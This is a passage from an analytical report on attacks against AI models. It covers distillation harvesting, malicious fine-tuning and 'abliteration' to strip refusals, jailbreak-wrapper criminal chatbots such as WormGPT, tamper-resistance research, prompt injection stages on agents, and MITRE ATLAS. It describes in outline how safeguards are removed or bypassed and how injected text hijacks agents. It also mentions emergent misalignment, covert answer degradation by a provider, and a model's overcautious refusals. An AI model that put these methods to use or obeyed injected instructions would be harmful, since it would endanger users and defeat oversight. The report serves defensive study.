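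Harvesters can also move to an easier target. Zhipu first tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's stronger safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model. Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Restricting access may be the most reliable defence, but a company can't use it for models it wants to sell widely.

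*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gave a pessimistic verdict in July, before most of these results. The new figures are a reason to be less pessimistic about hidden reasoning. They are less reassuring about ordinary answers, because any paying customer must be able to read those, and a proxy can resell them.

### What honest customers lose

Some of the new defences restrict things that honest developers do. A program conversing with Claude resends the earlier messages with each new one, along with Claude's encrypted reasoning. Harvesters found they could change the earlier messages to make Claude reveal that reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before the reasoning have changed. The check applies to every account using Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but for four other models, including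 Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

Developers often edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation or changing an agent's tools halfway through a task. They can use Anthropic's new features for these edits, or let the API drop the affected reasoning, in which case the model continues without it and may use many more tokens. OpenAI's API drops the affected reasoning automatically. A further restriction on some Claude models allows only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, to reuse it. This also protects customers, because reasoning can contain private information that nobody notices when sharing a transcript.

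According to 许, the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%, which is low but could still mean up to 1,000 blocked requests in every million honest ones. Anthropic charges for those blocked requests as well.

The larger loss is that customers can't see how a model reached its answer. O'Shei argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents, because the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions often appears in its reasoning. A summary may omit that sign. The developer can still read the full reasoning, but it isn't watching each customer's agent and may not know what the customer would consider a mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much less a student model learns from summaries. Similar figures on how many errors human supervisors miss when they see only summaries would be useful.

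Developers can also give suspected harvesters worse answers. *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents a way to choose a model's words so that its reasoning is less useful for training other models. At a setting where the original model still solved 80% of problems, the accuracy of a model trained on its reasoning fell from 62% to about 45%. The reasoning looked mostly normal but contained strange passages, such as computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that harvesters could get around the method by filtering the text.

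Secretly giving worse answers also undermines trust, because a customer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the provider wrongly suspected them of distillation. Clubic's *Anthropic s'excuse* (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised in June for an undisclosed filter in Fable 5 that degraded answers to suspected distillers, and promised to be more open about its restrictions. Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts. An open refusal is fairer, but it alerts real harvesters that they have been noticed.

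### Washington's response

In an April White House memorandum quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of running coordinated campaigns through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". By May, both houses of Congress were working on bills, according to Fudan University, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were coordinating through the Frontier Model Forum. The House bills include H.R. 8283.

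Anthropic has tied the issue to US limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which it supports. It argues that much of the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends on copying US models, which itself takes advanced chips, so people are wrong to see that progress as proof that the limits don't work. The argument has some merit, since a lab needs computing power to train on what it collects. But copying may also weaken the limits, because a lab that can buy good answers through a proxy may need fewer chips to catch up.

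Sharing information is the least controversial of the official proposals. The agencies want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see, which would help against a harvester who spreads requests across several of them. It might also make it harder for harvesters to move to the least protected model, as Zhipu did. But companies have a financial reason to do less than they could, because harvesters pay for what they use. Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful" revenue, involving trillions of tokens, by turning them away. In its filing to go public, it estimated that customers who broke its rules in any way, not only through distillation, brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

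Sanctions would be much harsher than account bans because they can cut a company off from US suppliers and banks. They could deter a large global company such as Alibaba more than they would deter a proxy service that can reopen under another name. They would also require better public evidence than the advisory offers. For DeepSeek, that evidence should at least date the alleged copying to a time when the copied models existed.

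## How do malicious fine-tuners remove a model's safeguards, and who does it?

A malicious fine-tuner removes a model's safeguards on purpose, whereas a company that trains a student model on another model's answers may lose them by accident. The model has already learned a great deal about chemistry, programming and persuasion, so the fine-tuner mainly has to train it to use that knowledge for harmful requests.

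### Why a little training is enough

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's API for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including ones that weren't among the examples.

This was ordinary fine-tuning. It minimised the same loss as distillation, which made the answers in the ten examples more probable. A shop teaching a chatbot about its products would use the same method with different examples.

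Suppose a model has a 1% chance of starting a helpful answer to a dangerous question and otherwise refuses. The start of that answer adds about 4.6 to the loss. If the model could continue fluently from there, each later token would add much less. Training would then push hardest on the choice between answering and refusing, and every example would push in the same direction. This simplified account would explain how ten examples can outweigh the thousands or millions that developers use for safety training.

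It would also explain why a model's abilities mostly survive. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from four OpenAI models and then gave them MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Three scored about as well as before, and GPT-4.1 mini scored worse.

Honest customers can weaken safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, though less so than malicious fine-tuning did. The model may lose some of its safety training, or learn to put helpfulness ahead of safety. A school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor could therefore end up with a less safe chatbot, so weakened safeguards alone aren't proof that someone attacked the model.

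### The provider's computers or the attacker's own

The attacker can train the model through a provider's API or download its weights.

| | Fine-tuning API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the training | The provider | The attacker |
| What the provider or developer can inspect | The uploaded examples, the finished model and its answers | Nothing |
| What they can do about misuse | Reject the examples, delete the model or ban the customer | Nothing about copies that people have already downloaded |
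| What the attacker gets | Access to a hosted model, possibly a closed one | A copy to keep, change and share |

*Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending fine-tuning services, points out that fine-tuning through an API leaves the provider responsible for safety, because the provider trains and hosts the customer's model. The provider could also face legal liability for what the model produces.

Providers have not always used this control well. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues tested fine-tuning services for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock, which offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, screened customers' training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not. The researchers' strongest method produced near-maximum harmfulness scores on all the main models they tested. Each training job took between 1.5 and 4 hours and cost about $50 on average, which is far more than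 $0.20 but unlikely to deter a criminal.

Another AI model assigned these scores based on whether answers to 60 harmful requests were specific and convincing, though such answers can still be wrong. Murphy and colleagues call a fine-tuned model without safeguards an "evil twin", just as capable as the original, but MMLU tests general knowledge and doesn't measure whether the model's instructions for a crime would work.

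Attackers can disguise harmful training data, as Wang and Luan describe. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) shows that even harmless-looking data can weaken a model's refusals. The paper recommends testing how a model behaves after fine-tuning as well as checking the training examples. It also notes that commercial services may have further protections, such as human review, that its experiments didn't cover.

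OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, one of the largest. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026, and in July it excluded customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start training jobs. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, so it is unclear whether misuse was the cause. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January.

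Nobody can close the other route, fine-tuning open-weight models, in this way. Each of Murphy and colleagues' training jobs on two small open-weight models took about 15 minutes on data-centre chips. Anyone who rents such chips can repeat the training as often as they like.

### Editing the weights directly

Some people remove refusals without training the model on any examples. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Someone can find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and change the weights to suppress it, a method users call "abliteration". This isn't strictly fine-tuning, but the attacker needs the same control over the weights and wants the same result.

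Removing a model's safeguards used to require some understanding of how language models work. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by an AI security company, reports that a free program called Heretic automated the process in late 2025. Before its release, people published about 89 newly uncensored models a month on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month. People used Heretic to make just over half of the new uncensored models in early 2026.

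The edited models still refuse some requests. An earlier study cited by 10a Labs found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. A newer test from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, a US military research centre, found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on edited models. The tests used different models and requests, so they don't show whether editing has improved.

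### Removing refusals is easier than adding ability

A model that never refuses may still be unable to do what a criminal wants. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, distinguishes two kinds of training data. One omits refusals and moral objections so that the model learns to answer everything. The other contains harmful material meant to make the model better at producing similar material.

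OpenAI tested both changes before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

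They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For cybersecurity, they gave it 264 practice hacking challenges and a computer terminal.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

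Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the experts' roughly 20%. But the fine-tuned model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite training on similar material.

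The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Its main weaknesses were in working as an agent, such as managing its time poorly and abandoning promising approaches. None of the models, including o3, could complete the simulated attacks on whole networks without hints.

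OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach "High" capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means that a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The advisers' conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the test and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent ones, all except publishing clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology but didn't share them, even with METR. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model generally scored no higher than o3, but without the thresholds they can't check OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below them. METR's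 nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published review, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the three rival open-weight models. This strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the danger from models already available. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering the total risk as well as the increase.

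### What tests of newer models show

Open-weight models have improved greatly since gpt-oss, but no developer or institute seems to have published the same kind of test on a 2026 model. The closest is Anthropic's September test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai (Zhipu). *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's researchers removed the model's safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Neither result shows how much more capable an attacker could make the model with specialist training.

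Other evaluators tested newer models as released and often found few safeguards to remove:

- **GLM-5.2:** The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI set GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could have harmful uses. It refused none of them.
- **DeepSeek V4-Pro:** AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes occasional refusals. The testers got past them by repeating the task a few times.
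- **Kimi K3:** The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers a joint evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Moonshot's model helped with offensive hacking "without pushback".

An attacker doesn't need to fine-tune a model that already complies with harmful requests, so the growing abilities of open-weight models may matter more than how easily their refusals can be removed. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

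OpenAI's cybersecurity training improved its model so little that a hacker might do better to wait a few months for a stronger open-weight model than to pay for an expensive training run. But the experiment used one older model, and a newer one might improve more with training.

### When the model changes too much

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the fine-tuner didn't mean to change. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers on other subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Unlike a model that merely complies with harmful requests, a model with emergent misalignment may give harmful advice in response to an innocent question.

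*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers to general questions from zero to 40.7%. The model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the share of misaligned answers only to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

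In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models behaved much worse on some questions than on others. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning gave some indication of which questions these would be.

Criminals usually want an obedient assistant, and may have little use for one that gives them bad advice or writes unsafe code for their own websites. Emergent misalignment could therefore be a nuisance to someone who trains a model on a narrow set of malicious examples. A fine-tuner could test for it and start again, but the tests would have to cover more than the task the training was meant to improve.

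### Hobbyists, researchers and states

Hobbyists do most of this work in public. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, from at least 1,055 accounts, 61% of which had published only one. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on home computers. Three accounts made 52% of these copies. An AI model sorted all these entries without human checks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

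The copies make uncensored models hard to withdraw, because people can still download them from other accounts or websites if Hugging Face removes the original. Hugging Face later removed one of the three busiest copying accounts, but other copies of that account's models remained available.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed for unauthorised access or for generating malicious code, but not every model without refusals is designed for these purposes. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for "offensive cyber" while leaving up other models with similar descriptions. The company didn't explain the difference.

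Some people want an uncensored model for sexual stories or role-play, and others dislike a chatbot that lectures them. In 2025 the US company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that would discuss subjects censored in China. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the Heretic software, describes removing safeguards as removing "censorship" and says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". That fairly describes what the software does, but the harm depends on which questions the model can answer.

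Software built on these models gives a better idea of what people do with them. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware. The rest could have legitimate or harmful uses. The count doesn't measure how many people used the tools or committed crimes with them.

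Businesses also take part. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, paid the creator of a popular family of uncensored models to make one for its service, according to 10a Labs. Members of the same community then made 73 copies of it, so it spread much as a hobbyist's model does.

Researchers remove safeguards to measure risks and test defences. Some keep the altered models private, as OpenAI did with its versions of gpt-oss, but published findings can still help other people remove safeguards. Arditi, whose research established the scientific basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about the debate over uncensored models.

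States have the skills and money to retrain open-weight models, and could do so on their own computers without anyone else noticing. There seems to be no public evidence of a particular state doing this to remove safeguards, but a state would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that the practice is rare.

### What is inside a criminal chatbot?

Criminals sell chatbots with names such as WormGPT, advertising them as able to write phishing emails or malicious code. Researchers have usually found these products to be simpler than the specially trained models their names suggest.

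The original WormGPT appeared in 2023 and used GPT-J, an open-source model, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*. Its creator shut it down, but other sellers adopted the name. In 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks traced two later versions to Grok, xAI's hosted model, and Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes the Grok version as a "wrapper", meaning the seller passed customers' requests to Grok with standing instructions meant to bypass its safeguards.

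*Malla* (2024), an earlier study of criminal AI services, found that sellers often put a new name on an uncensored model that already existed.

| Product | Model underneath | How it avoids refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J | Uses a model without the restrictions of mainstream chatbots |
| WormGPT version advertised in February 2025 | Grok | Standing instructions that jailbreak the model |
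| Another later WormGPT version | Mixtral | A jailbreak |
| DarkGPT | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Uses an older model that the researchers classed as uncensored |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Uses an uncensored model that anyone could download |

Of these products, only FreedomGPT clearly ran on a model that someone had retrained to remove its restrictions, and that model was already free to download. Many sellers are therefore jailbreakers or resellers, and buyers may be paying for something they could get for free. CyberScoop reports that most chatbots sold under the WormGPT name combine open-source models with other tools, so retrained models may be more common among products that researchers haven't examined closely.

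The choice of model also affects how easily someone can shut the product down. xAI can close the account behind a Grok wrapper or improve Grok's safeguards, but Mistral can't disable a copy of Mixtral on a criminal's own computer. But a hosted model may be more capable. In the *Malla* tests, OpenAI's two older hosted models wrote better malicious code and phishing emails than the two uncensored open-weight ones. That advantage has probably shrunk as open-weight models have improved.

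### Can a developer make safeguards permanent?

A provider with a fine-tuning API can check the training data, test the finished model and monitor how the customer uses it. Murphy and colleagues showed that checking the data isn't enough. Testing the model should catch a general loss of refusals, but might miss one that appears only with a hidden trigger. Monitoring the model's answers also helps, because the attacker eventually has to ask for something harmful.

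A developer that publishes a model's weights needs safeguards that survive later training, a property called tamper resistance. One approach is to try to stop the model from learning to comply with harmful requests. Another is to try to make the whole model useless if someone trains it on harmful material.

Many of these methods rehearse an attack during the developer's own training. They minimise a sum of this kind:

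ordinary training loss at θ + λ × R(θ′)

Here θ is the weights the developer will release, and θ′ is what they would become after a short simulated attack. R is a penalty for an unwanted result, such as the model complying with harmful requests, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The formula protects the model against the simulated attack, but not necessarily against a real attacker who continues for longer.

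Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested this weakness with six defences on four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They attacked each combination at three learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step, for 72 runs in all. Every run left the model more harmful than when training began, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, a Llama model at the highest learning rate, all six defended versions ended with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended one's.

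The defences sometimes helped. One kept one model's harmfulness low throughout the training, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable. But the attackers in these experiments kept using the same ordinary method, while a real attacker could adapt to the defence. Zloczower and colleagues also cite earlier work in which two well-known defences, TAR and RepNoise, failed after small changes to the training set-up or data.

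A defence against fine-tuning may also fail against direct editing. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that these safeguards left harmful knowledge from pretraining in place, so an attacker could unlock it without teaching the model anything. The paper's proposed method, which includes simulated editing in the safety training, reduced the success of both kinds of attack. Like other rehearsed defences, it may fail against edits the developer didn't expect.

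The developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering text that contains it out of the pretraining data. If a model wasn't trained on detailed text about a biological weapon, removing its refusals won't reveal that information. The attacker would have to find the missing text and train the model on it, which is much harder than removing refusals.

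Filtering has to be thorough to work. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss not to refuse, then did the same with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so halving the data had no clear effect. A model can learn a subject from half of the available text, so this doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*, but it shows that reducing the data doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it.

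### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models have large benefits that would be lost if every model were closed. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own computers without sending confidential records to an AI company. Users can adapt the model to their work and keep using it after its developer stops supporting it, whereas OpenAI's customers will lose their fine-tuned models when OpenAI retires the originals. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research, and backdoor scanners need access to a model's weights.

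Open models are also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the two closed Claude models it also tested. Lower prices help criminals, but they also help small companies that want to find flaws in their own software. Those companies may also find a closed model's safeguards frustrating. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of SaferAI's hacking tasks that the testers couldn't finish the benchmark.

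The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack both the skill and the motive to remove safeguards, and that the main worry is highly motivated attackers. This was more reassuring when removing safeguards took some expertise. Refusals in an open-weight model still stop casual misuse, but they are weak protection against anyone willing to download an uncensored copy.

The case for publication therefore depends mostly on what a model can do without its refusals. Murphy and colleagues recommend that before releasing any model that others can fine-tune, developers show that it couldn't cause severe harm even if all its safeguards failed. A model could pass this test even if it would help someone write sexual fiction, but not if it could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon.

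Developers can also release a model in stages. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This gave defenders a chance to find and fix some flaws before attackers had the same tool. Two weeks is very little time for organisations that may take months to update their software, but any delay has to come before publication because Z.ai can't take the weights back afterwards.

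## How do these attackers differ from traditional hackers?

A traditional hacker breaks into a computer system. Poisoners, injectors and scrapers can usually attack without breaking in, and someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it doesn't enter anyone's system. This difference affects what an attack costs, what evidence it leaves and whether the victim can repair the damage.

### A conventional break-in

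Suppose a criminal wants a company's customer records. A typical intrusion has four stages:

1. **Entry:** The criminal emails an employee a link to a fake login page, and the employee types in a password.
2. **Foothold:** The criminal logs in and registers a device of their own on the account, so that a new password may not shut them out.
3. **Movement:** They search the network, find an administrator's password in a shared file, and use it to reach the customer database.
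4. **Theft or damage:** They copy the records and threaten to publish them unless the company pays.

The company has a chance to notice the criminal at every stage. Security staff describe such intrusions with ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. For business networks, the October version lists 15 tactics (goals such as getting in or stealing passwords) and 227 techniques for achieving them, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

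### Which stages each attacker skips

The prompt injector follows this pattern most closely. In the attack on Maria's assistant, the stranger got in by sending an email. They didn't need a foothold or an administrator's password, because the assistant could already read Maria's files and send messages.

Prompt injectors who want lasting control go through the stages of a traditional hack that simpler injections skip. *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection* (Heaton, 2026) outlines a seven-stage model by Schneier and co-authors, who call these attacks "promptware" and compare them with conventional malware campaigns. After the first injection, the attacker gets past the model's safeguards, finds out which tools the model can use, stores instructions in its memory, sends it new commands over the internet, spreads to other users, and finally steals data or money.

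Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated several of these stages on the OpenClaw agent in February 2026, according to MITRE (2026). Their web page made the agent run a program that planted instructions for later sessions and let the researchers send new commands from a remote server. Heaton mentions another demonstration, in which the title of a calendar invitation started a hidden video stream of the victim. These experiments show that an injector can carry out a full intrusion, though one who only wants to steal a single file doesn't need to.

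The poisoner only has to publish text. The developer's own crawler collects it, and training stores its effect in the weights, where it remains for as long as the model is in use. This is a kind of foothold, but the poisoner can't use it to search the developer's network or change the plan later. If the text never reaches the training data, the poisoner may not find out.

A scraper uses the same API as a paying customer and doesn't need a foothold inside the provider's systems, because the scraper wants the model's answers. Most of the difficulty is in getting access, and proxy services open new accounts as fast as the provider closes them.

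A malicious fine-tuner who downloads a model's weights skips all four stages and at first has no victim. The harm starts when someone uses the altered model, perhaps to write the phishing email for an ordinary break-in.

### Cost, evidence and the law

The table compares the typical case for each attacker.

| | Conventional intruder | Model poisoner | Prompt injector | Data scraper | Malicious fine-tuner |
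|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they exploit | Flaws in code, stolen passwords, deceived people | A developer's need for other people's data | A model's tendency to follow instructions it reads | A service that has to answer its customers | Safeguards that more training can undo |
| Access needed | Entry to a private system | A page or dataset that the developer will collect | A page, email or file that the model will read | One account or thousands | Downloaded weights or a fine-tuning API |
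| Skill and cost | From very low to very high | Low to write the text, higher to get enough of it collected | Low for a simple injection, higher against a well-defended agent | Low for each answer, high for millions | Low to remove refusals, high to add abilities |
| Reliability | High if the software has the flaw, lower for phishing | Uncertain | Varies with the wording, the model and the number of attempts | High for ordinary answers, lower for hidden reasoning | High for removing refusals, low for adding abilities |
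| Trace left | Logins, files and network traffic | The published text, perhaps in a web archive | The planted text and any record of the agent's actions | The provider's logs | None with downloaded weights, unless someone publishes the result |
| Attribution | Difficult, but tools, servers and targets offer clues | Difficult if anyone could have posted the text | Easy when a site owner plants it on their own page, hard for an email | Possible from payments and request patterns, which only the provider sees | Possible through an API, very hard otherwise |
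| Repair | Patch the flaw, remove the intruder, change passwords | Retrain the model or limit what it can do | Limit what the agent can do | Close accounts and hide reasoning | None for copies already downloaded |
| Legality | A crime in most countries | Often unclear, since publishing false text is usually legal | Unclear for a hidden message, more clearly a crime if it causes a theft | Usually a breach of contract, with fraud if the accounts are stolen | Often legal, depending on the licence and later use |

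Prompt injection is more like phishing than like an attack on a software flaw in how reliably it works. A working exploit for a particular version of a program tends to work on every computer running that version, whereas an injection or a phishing email may need many attempts.

The legal differences largely concern permission. Laws against hacking usually depend on whether someone was authorised to enter a system. A scraper with an account was authorised to ask questions, so the dispute is over what the scraper did with the answers. A fine-tuner may have had the developer's permission to modify the model under an open licence.

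### Why a learned behaviour is hard to patch

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that the resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection has misled people who know the older attack well. In both attacks, a system treats an attacker's data as an instruction, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that only SQL injection can be completely fixed.

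SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website finds an order by inserting the customer's text directly into a command. An attacker can type text that the database runs as an extra command, such as one that lists every customer. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. They write the command with an empty slot and send the customer's text separately. The database treats whatever is in the slot as a value to look up, so no wording can turn it into a command.

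A database can take user input through a separate slot, so that it never runs the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it reads the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Marking untrusted text and training the model make an attack harder but not impossible. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

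David C proposes instead thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing access the attacker doesn't have. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they should assume the trick will sometimes work, and should limit the damage it can do.

One way to do this is to limit the model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, an idea from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to Maria's files than the stranger does. This would have stopped the theft, but it would also have stopped the assistant from using those files to answer a customer's email for Maria. David C accepts that some jobs may be unsuitable for a language model because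 the remaining risk is too high.

The NCSC article also recommends detailed logs of what the model read, wrote and did. An attacker will probably need several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning. The article gives much less support to filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways, and it warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" the attack.

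The argument is convincing about models, but a system also contains ordinary software, which developers can repair. EchoLeak depended partly on gaps in a link filter and a browser policy. Developers can close such gaps even if the model remains just as easy to fool. The CaMeL design, which David C cites with approval, goes further by using ordinary software to limit what an agent may do with untrusted information.

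The same division applies to the other kinds of attacker. OpenAI and Google could block the theft of a model's last layer because it relied on particular API settings. A developer who finds a planted belief can't correct a faulty line of code, and has to retrain the model or train it further, then test whether the belief is gone. Developers can't fix an uncensored model that is already on a stranger's computer.

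Even a complete fix can take a long time to spread. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of leaks before better defaults made the attacks rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

### How MITRE adapted its catalogue

MITRE created a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) that conventional security models remain essential but don't fully cover the entry points that AI adds to a system. ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK, with tactics as columns and techniques underneath.

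*What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training site CyberDefenders, counts 14 tactics that ATLAS takes from ATT&CK and two new ones. "AI Model Access" covers ways to reach a model, from querying it to holding its weights. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as building a backdoor or training a copy of the target to practise on. For shared tactics, such as reconnaissance, MITRE refers to the ATT&CK version. An investigator can therefore describe a stolen password and the poisoned dataset it led to as parts of one attack.

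The May 2026 release of ATLAS had 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to a copy of the data file from MITRE (2026). CyberDefenders counts about 170 techniques, including the more specific sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. ATLAS has grown quickly since September 2025, when MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies, but this growth doesn't measure how much more often people attack AI. Cunningham and Dotter describe a project in which 16 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, helped write new entries, and MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

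A better guide to real use is the maturity label that MITRE gives each technique:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realised:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE rated prompt injection, memory poisoning and the theft of passwords from an agent's settings "demonstrated". It rated only a few techniques "realised", including tampering with software an agent depends on and sending data out through an agent's tools.

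CyberDefenders describes the case studies as "real attacks on real systems", which is misleading. Security researchers were behind all four in the OpenClaw investigation. One researcher found hundreds of agents' control panels open to the internet and obtained passwords through them. Others hid a malicious instruction in an add-on and exploited flaws in the site that distributed it to make it look trustworthy. It was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. Another researcher found a way to take over a computer after a single click on a link. The fourth case is HiddenLayer's experiment. The guide's opening example is also an exercise, in which Microsoft employees attacked their own company's system.

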